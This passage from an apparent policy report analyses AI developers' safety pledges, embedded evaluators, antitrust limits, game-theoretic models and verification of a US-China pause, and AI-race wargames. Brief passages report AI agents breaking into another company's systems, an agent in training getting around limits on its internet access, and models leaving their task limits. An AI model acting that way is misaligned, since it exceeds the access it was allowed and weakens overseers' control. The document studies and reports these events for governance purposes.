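A company can also end a promise by amending its policy instead of using an exit clause. Rivals can see in advance what would trigger an exit clause, but a company can amend its policy for any reason. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it built a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully meeting that promise. A spokesperson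 called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but it lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the company had also promised.

There is a good case for exit clauses. An exit clause works like the threat to stop cooperating in the repeated game described earlier. It prevents the careful developer from being undercut indefinitely and gives the rival a reason to keep its own safeguards. A developer that promised to keep its safeguards whatever happened would give up that deterrent.

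But the same clauses can let one departure trigger others. Suppose five developers have agreed to a safety standard, and each has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning it in a given year for reasons of its own, such as a shortage of money. The chance that all five stay is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If every developer's exit clause applies as soon as anyone leaves, the standard has about a 41 per cent chance of collapsing within the year. If the clauses apply only after two developers have left, that chance falls to about 8 per cent, but when just one developer leaves, the other four must tolerate being undercut.

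A developer that wrongly believes a rival has dropped its safeguards will drop its own, just as it would if the belief were true, and its rivals will then have a real reason to follow. Clauses that let an outsider judge whether a rival has dropped its safeguards would reduce this danger, but only if the outsider could see what happens inside the companies.

### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* gave its name to the idea that developers should slow down without stopping. Signing a letter commits a company to very little. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and he thought a more capable group of agents could repeat the attack on Hugging Face on a disastrous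 scale within 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give a permanent team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, regardless of what its rivals did.

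A company can more easily accept evaluators on its own than limit its own rate of progress. Evaluators take up staff time and may publish something embarrassing, but they don't by themselves slow the company's research. A company that limited its progress alone would lose ground to every rival that did not. Anthropic therefore promised unconditionally to accept evaluators, and asked for coordination on limiting the rate of progress.

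Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He called the evaluators "a great idea" and wrote "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and did not promise that xAI would do anything. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together and that each company could decide for itself when to wait. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

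This exchange resembles Osgood's reciprocal concessions, since one side moved first and invited the others to follow. But Altman may have matched the promise for reasons that had little to do with reassuring Anthropic. His company was under criticism for the Hugging Face attack, and both firms were preparing to go public. Competition for staff may also have played a part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, a developer may copy a safety promise to hire good researchers, without caring whether its rivals keep theirs. This would still improve safety as long as researchers kept caring about it.

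### What the evaluators can see and publish

A promise of "employee-like access" leaves most of the terms open. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, explains why the terms matter in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which testers cannot learn from the model alone.

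Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors published their findings. This rule is common in computer security because publishing a weakness early helps attackers, but it also gives a company some control over when findings are published. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited the agency's earlier report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

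METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, made its own demands public on 14 October. It wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about what a company had withheld or blacked out. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more willing to make concessions. METR's public demands came too late to explain much of that change, but Anthropic's promise of 12 September had probably strengthened METR's bargaining position, because the company would have looked foolish if the best-known evaluator had refused its terms.

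Under the agreement, six METR employees work at Anthropic with company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories that both sides defined beforehand, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks each redaction was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it can make exceptions when the risk is serious enough.

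METR is so far the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

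| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Promised as ongoing | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague working on the same risks | Pre-approved staff, or others after involving OpenAI |
| Publishing | No veto, narrow deletions | Two reports, with deletions of confidential material |

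NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

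Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. The most useful protection is Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers can draw their own conclusions.

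Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the four assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned its commitments under the White House Accord but not the pledge. His conclusion seems fair. A four-month project on set questions is useful, but employees can normally talk to a colleague without involving the company. OpenAI may have intended to offer less from the start, or it may have found that full access put its trade secrets at risk, as Anthropic also feared. Apollo's term should end in about March 2027 if the team started in November. The pilot will look like a cautious beginning if OpenAI then renews it with wider access, and like a retreat if access stays the same or shrinks.

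Anthropic has kept more of its promise, but not all of it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither company has delivered full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Both companies also chose their own evaluators, though there is some sign that these evaluators publish uncomfortable findings. NPR links to a METR assessment, dated 5 November, of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development, and says the report alarmed people in the field.

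METR now works inside both rivals, but only the findings it publishes could help each learn whether the other keeps its word. Its team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other projects with the company. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which limits information to a closed group. These rules are necessary because neither company would admit evaluators who might carry secrets to the other. But they also mean that an evaluator who saw one company quietly weakening its safeguards could not privately warn the other.

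### Training pauses and delayed releases

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Eight days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

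These decisions were costly because OpenAI delayed using expensive chips and selling a new product. But its agents had already broken into another company's systems, and another attack could have brought more lawsuits and frightened investors it hoped to attract. Even a developer with no interest in restraint would have had reason to stop. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI can stop a large project when it sees a danger to itself. They are much weaker evidence that it would hold back a safe and profitable model to give its rivals time.

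OpenAI also didn't use the pauses to bargain. It didn't offer to extend them if others joined in, and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a judgement about its own systems. Zuckerberg's account of Meta's delay raises the same doubt, as does Anthropic's pause in some of its riskier training over the summer, which also followed break-ins by its models.

Anthropic's delay of the first Claude is a better example of restraint, because no accident forced it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. An earlier release might have sped up the AI race, but OpenAI sped it up anyway by launching ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic then released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

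In October 2023, a report on costly signals by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner praised the delay and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off elsewhere. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, that the report could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. This was one of several quarrels before the board briefly removed Altman in November.

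Altman's reported complaint was about damage to OpenAI and did not address whether the report's interpretation of Anthropic was correct. That interpretation is open to doubt. Anthropic was a young company in 2022 and may have been less ready to serve millions of customers than it later implied. It also kept quiet about the delay until it was over, so the delay could not reassure anyone at the time. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to release their own. If so, rivals knew about the model but not about Anthropic's restraint, and the delay failed to slow the race as intended. Competitors have to be able to see restraint for it to influence them, which is a strong argument for embedded evaluators.

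### What competition law allows

The second step of Amodei's plan, an agreement among developers to limit their progress, may be illegal. He calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, their customers would have fewer and weaker products to choose from, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

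A safety motive might not protect AI developers' agreements from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence for assuming that competition itself was harmful, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. In 1969 the Justice Department also sued the main American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers, who had presented the arrangement as cooperation on clean air, settled without admitting guilt. Officials may therefore be suspicious when competitors say they need to work together for the public good.

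Even a public offer can lead to antitrust action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell a rival how they could end a price war. A chief executive who announced that his company would delay its next model if a named competitor did the same would be taking a similar risk. These cases concerned prices, bids and car parts, so a court might treat a slowdown in dangerous research more leniently, but a company's lawyers would probably still advise against making the offer.

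Much of what the developers have done so far carries less legal risk. A company may slow down or admit evaluators on its own, and it may copy a rival's published policy if the two have no agreement to do so. Joint testing is also easier to defend than a joint delay, because customers gain information and lose no products. The law therefore encourages developers to make separate pledges that each can withdraw on its own, and makes it harder for them to replace exit clauses with a firm agreement.

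The government could remove the antitrust obstacle. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress could grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act also protects companies that join voluntary agreements the government has approved and supervises. But the Trump administration seems unlikely to encourage a slowdown, since the president had already set aside an early testing order for fear of losing ground to China.

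A law that binds every developer would avoid the problem because it requires no agreement between them. In November, Amodei proposed one that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI-driven research. Mowshowitz supports requiring risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write the requirement tightly enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming it.

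A reluctant company can also use competition law as an excuse. Several OpenAI executives have said that leading developers should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if necessary, according to Prothom Alo. A company that is serious about this can ask the Justice Department about a specific plan and publish the answer. The request would require little beyond legal fees, and refusing to make it would suggest that the law was not the main reason for the company's reluctance.

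## A verified pause between rival powers

Amodei's plan ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones, because an American law can slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to discuss AI risks and report incidents, but neither has proposed a joint pause. Researchers have worked out what a pause would need, and one has calculated how long it might hold.

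### Two designs for a pause

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published Plan A. In this scenario the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They pause frontier development in 2035, when models match top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute and trains models only in data centres that inspectors audit.

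Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stricter terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model took, and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

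MIRI's draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much compute today. The restrictions might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for them does not yet exist.

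Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to work out what any agreement of this type must achieve. Each country needs enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes development, and both must be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan took the main technical inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements and assumed how much each country values survival and power, so the dates that follow are worked examples, not forecasts.

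### How fast a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower. Gan measures their capability on a scale that starts at 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. If F is the leader's capability and B the follower's, the follower advances at the rate

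dB/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(B)/φ(0) + δ(F − B).

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and accelerates at rate γ as the follower installs more chips. φ is research productivity, which rises with capability because better models help build their successors. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader's work. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap between them, and it stops if the follower catches up.

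Because diffusion fades as the gap narrows, a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than the follower's initial pace suggests. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the follower is 40 points behind, its own research adds a constant 1 point a month, and diffusion closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 5 points a month, and at that pace it would catch up in 8 months. But it has less to copy as it gets closer, so catching up takes ln(1 + 0.1 × 40/1)/0.1, or about 16 months.

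In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the diffusion rate, 10.6 per cent of the gap per month, to fit them. The model therefore shows how a six-month lead could last a year, but it is not evidence that the American lead would last that long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan's follower would also take only six months if it relied entirely on its own research to keep pace.

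### Why the response window shrinks

In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, which they use to serve customers and study safety. The capability gap between them stays the same, but the later the follower starts to cheat, the more chips it can use.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. After 24 months of the pause, the follower has 16 times its initial compute, and its own research would run four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over the same period.

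The leader's response window is the time it has to answer a violation before the violation becomes decisive. It equals the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. Inspectors who need ten months to uncover a secret programme would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow by month 12, because the follower could then catch up in 8.61 months.

### The two conditions for an agreement

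Gan models the decision to keep or break the pause as a one-round game. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if neither gets ahead. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

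| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. In the repeated version described earlier, the prospect of later rounds deterred cheating, whereas here the deterrent is the chance that the rival will discover it in time to respond. The rival's threat to restart its own programme is believable because, once it discovers cheating, racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6.

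Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of a discovery within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). A country that cheats gets 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and 3.2 if it does not, so it prefers to comply if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw).

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 1.5 ≥ 2.2e^(−mw), so m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

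Each country must also want the agreement after subtracting the burden of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27m. This requires 2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/w ≤ 0.0556, so the window w must be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
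|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries would do better to race than to pay for enough monitoring. Even before then, the agreement is possible but not certain, because racing is also an equilibrium, as in the repeated game.

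The monitoring in this example is also weaker than most governments would accept. At the start of the pause, it needs only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, because that is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To raise the chance of catching it to 90 per cent, each side would have to spend about 5.2, but its whole gain from cooperating is 1.5. Gan's condition therefore suits a government that trusts its rival to weigh the risks of cheating, but not one that wants protection from a reckless rival.

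### What lengthens or shortens the pause

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never |
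| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the critical window to 3.45 months. Doubling the cost raises it to 13.79 months, which is longer than the follower's catch-up time even on the first day. The example ends at month 31.8 because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that began cheating later could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

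Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by 32 per cent if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying the same cut to the assumed 10 per cent risk lowers it to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from a joint pause to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each side will accept a higher monitoring cost. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the pause remains worth keeping until month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the pause would still last longer than before if this raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent.

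An agreement that stopped both countries from adding chips would have a larger effect. The window shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing the stock of chips would keep it constant throughout the pause. It would also be longer, about 15 months in Gan's equation, because the 12-month figure assumes the follower keeps adding chips while it catches up. But developers need new chips to serve their customers, so a freeze would cost both economies far more than a ban on training.

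Gan's other checks show how much the dates depend on the inputs. In the simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent after a 36-month joint pause, compared with 40 and 10 per cent in the game. With the simulated figures, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. The pause therefore works only between month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and month 10.4. In a milder scenario, in which the leader's full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, the agreement fails almost immediately because cooperation brings too little benefit.

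Overtaking a paused leader also might not be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule in month 36 and still finishes first. Cheating helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack. The window shrinks in every version Gan tried, so that finding is more reliable than the dates. Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the example allows, so its designers would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or an earlier restart.

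### Checking that the other side has stopped

Gan's m stands for everything inspectors and spies might do to find a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that each model came from the training run its developer described, and that the model and its data meet the rules. For undeclared computing, they must confirm that known data centres did no other work and that no others are hidden. A country that cheats will exploit the weakest check, so excellent records from known sites are of little use if it can hide a large data centre.

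Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying a pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set up a registry of chips and their owners in less than a year. Inspectors would then visit data centres, count a random sample and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so monitors could also follow new chips from the production line. Finding the millions of chips already in use would be harder.

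Inspectors could use records of chip use to check what the declared machines have been doing. The operator logs every job, and inspectors re-run some of them to see whether they get the same result. They then add up the hours they can account for. In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm 6.8 million. The remaining 0.4 million may be harmless at one site, but twenty such sites would have 8 million unexplained hours between them, more than a whole data centre of this size could supply in a month. Those hours could be combined, because developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites.

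Inspectors could reduce this problem by limiting the connections between machines. Training a model on many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering customers' questions does not. Groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and only slow external ones could keep serving customers but would be very inefficient at joining a large training run. This suits a pause, which lets people keep using existing models.

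Hardware could eventually replace some of the visits. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. They warn that a determined state could probably get round all three until engineers have done much more work on them. Interviews, whistleblowers and spies are available sooner and can also reveal hidden sites, but their usefulness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

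| Method | What it can show | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | Where declared chips are | Under a year | Misses chips nobody declared |
| Records and re-run jobs | What declared chips did | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Small gaps add up |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether the records are complete | Months to years | Nobody has tested them against a hostile state |
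| New features inside chips | Location and activity | At least two years | Suspicion of hidden controls |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Violations of any kind | Soonest | Depends on people talking |

Specialists disagree about whether a pause could start before the new hardware is ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient now. They are more optimistic mainly because they would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, while the Oxford report looks for methods that even secretive military users could accept. Starting a pause soon would therefore require governments to tolerate far more intrusion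 than starting one later.

Rivals must also trust the monitoring equipment. Chinese officials suspected Nvidia's H20 chip of containing hidden controls, so they would be unlikely to accept a security chip designed in America. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest fitting each device with two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Testers could also take apart one device in every 1,000. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a single altered device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the monitored system, and the testers would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

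### What a request for inspection reveals

MIRI's draft would allow challenge inspections, in which one side demands to see a site it finds suspicious. The demand tests the other side's commitment even if the inspectors expect to find nothing, because that side must either let them in, which may expose secrets, or break its promise of access. The demand also tests the side that makes it, because if that side does nothing after a refusal, its rival learns that refusing carries no penalty.

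If a country has promised access, refusing inspectors breaks that promise but does not prove that the country is secretly training a model. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that inspectors could also presume it hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption is riskier because it can be wrong. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected nuclear waste sites in 1993 and went on to build nuclear weapons. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors for much of the 1990s and stopped cooperating in 1998, but American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

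How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an honest country would refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks its rival is 10 per cent likely to be cheating, and that a cheat would refuse 80 per cent of requests. If an honest country would refuse 20 per cent of them to protect its secrets, a refusal raises the estimate to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

If the two countries had agreed on a procedure that protected unrelated secrets, an honest country might refuse only 2 per cent of requests. A refusal would then raise the estimated chance that the country is cheating to about 82 per cent. Negotiators who protect legitimate secrets therefore make it harder for a cheat to use them as an excuse. When a country does refuse, inspectors can try to remove its stated reason, as testers can with a reluctant developer. For instance, they can offer to send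 staff from a neutral state or to accept power readings first.

Agreeing to an inspection lowers the estimate to less than 3 per cent in both cases, provided the inspectors arrive before anyone can move the evidence. Delay also matters when a country refuses an inspection. At month 18 in Gan's example, the leader has 7.1 months to respond, and a two-month argument about access would take more than a quarter of that. Gan assumes that every finding is public and true, so the game does not cover a dispute in which one side sees a violation and the other claims to be guarding a military secret. A treaty could deal with such disputes by requiring access within a set number of days and allowing a limited response, such as an earlier date for resuming development, if a country missed the deadline.

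### When transparency endangers security

Iraq's leaders had some reason to fear inspectors. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed the country, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman based a general argument on this kind of fear. As Gan summarises it, arms control is rare because the transparency that assures a rival that a country is complying can also threaten that country's security.

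The objection is strong for AI. A list of data centres for inspectors is also a list of targets, and records of training runs could help a rival build better models. An army or an intelligence agency may also use many of the same machines. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

They mainly propose a technical solution, in which equipment in a data centre would produce a short code for every job. This code, called a cryptographic commitment, would make it possible to check later whether the data had been changed, without revealing them. The owner would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded together. Software there would check whether the data matched the code and complied with the rules, then release only the verdict. Some leading chips already have features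 that could support such a scheme.

The neutral data centre does not exist, however, and it would be a major target for spies. The scheme would also not hide where the chips are. For military users, Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could seal and the owner could then move to a secret location. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors have less to see.

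Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Better methods can therefore weaken the trade-off. But missile inspectors, like the scientists who measured nuclear tests in 1988, could do their work without learning how to build the weapons. It is harder to let inspectors check a training run without showing them how to reproduce it.

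Gan's price for monitoring covers money and staff but not this danger. If each country also lost 0.5 in security by joining the agreement (an illustrative figure, not Gan's), the most either would pay for monitoring would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, and the critical window would rise to about 10.3 months. The pause would then stop being worthwhile just before month 6. If the loss were more than about 0.64, the pause would never be worthwhile. In this example, Coe and Vaynman would be right if each side's loss from exposure were a little over two-fifths of its gain from cooperating. Until someone builds and tests a neutral data centre, many defence ministries would probably put the loss at least that high.

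### Why a sincere promise may not last

Both governments could sign the pause intending to keep it and still break it later. Patell and Guest give two reasons this can happen in their study of a different promise, an American commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

They call the first the power-shift problem. A country that expects AI to make it far richer and stronger may find today's penalties trivial, and it may no longer need the cooperation that others could withdraw. A leading country that has paused is not yet in that position, but its temptation to break the pause grows with the gains it expects. If each country in Gan's example valued strategic control at 6 instead of 4, and everything else stayed the same, including how well inspections work, the critical window would rise to about 8.6 months. The pause would stop being worth keeping at about month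 12.

The second, the type-shift problem, is that leaders and their aims may change, as described earlier. Plan A's pause would begin in 2035 and continue through the American presidential election in 2036, and the next president might care more about beating China than about the risk of catastrophe. Existing leaders' aims might change too. A rival may expect those leaders to become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance, and nothing they did while weaker can fully disprove that.

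Continued diplomacy helps a little with the problem that a government's aims may change. Regular meetings let each government repeat its assurances and give the other a chance to notice a change of tone, though a government could repeat them without meaning them. Frequent reviews of the pause would add a harder test, since each new leader would have to admit inspectors again or refuse them.

A more drastic solution is to take the choice away from future leaders. Patell and Guest discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that make breaking a promise very difficult or impossible. For a pause, this could mean chips that will not run a large training job without a licence from both countries. A new president who wanted to resume would then have to bypass the licensing mechanism or build new chips, which would take time and might warn the rival. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate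 flaw in the mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways, so each country would have to trust that its rival had not planted one.

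## Wargames and simulated negotiations

Gan's mathematical model assumes that each country calculates correctly and acts as a single player. When people play out an AI race in a wargame, they misjudge each other, argue with their teammates and run out of time. Researchers have also begun using language models as negotiators, which lets them run thousands of negotiations, while real governments meet a few times a year. It is hard to tell which results come from the situation and which come from the rules, the players or the instructions.

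### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

Each turn covers two years. A team picks two actions of any kind, such as a blockade or a treaty proposal, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and they may keep their own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's budget and scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Research progresses through four levels and ends in "radically transformative AI", which would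 change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Teams can make any agreement they like. After a treaty, the facilitator may use an optional rule called the defection check and secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties have put more effort into verification.

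According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, companies in the games almost always raced each other when research was public. Company players spent much of their negotiating time telling governments how much safety mattered, but this was cheap talk, because they then put most of their research effort into making AI more capable. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one party with large research resources then tried to cheat. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Facilitators almost always offered a team about to deploy the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

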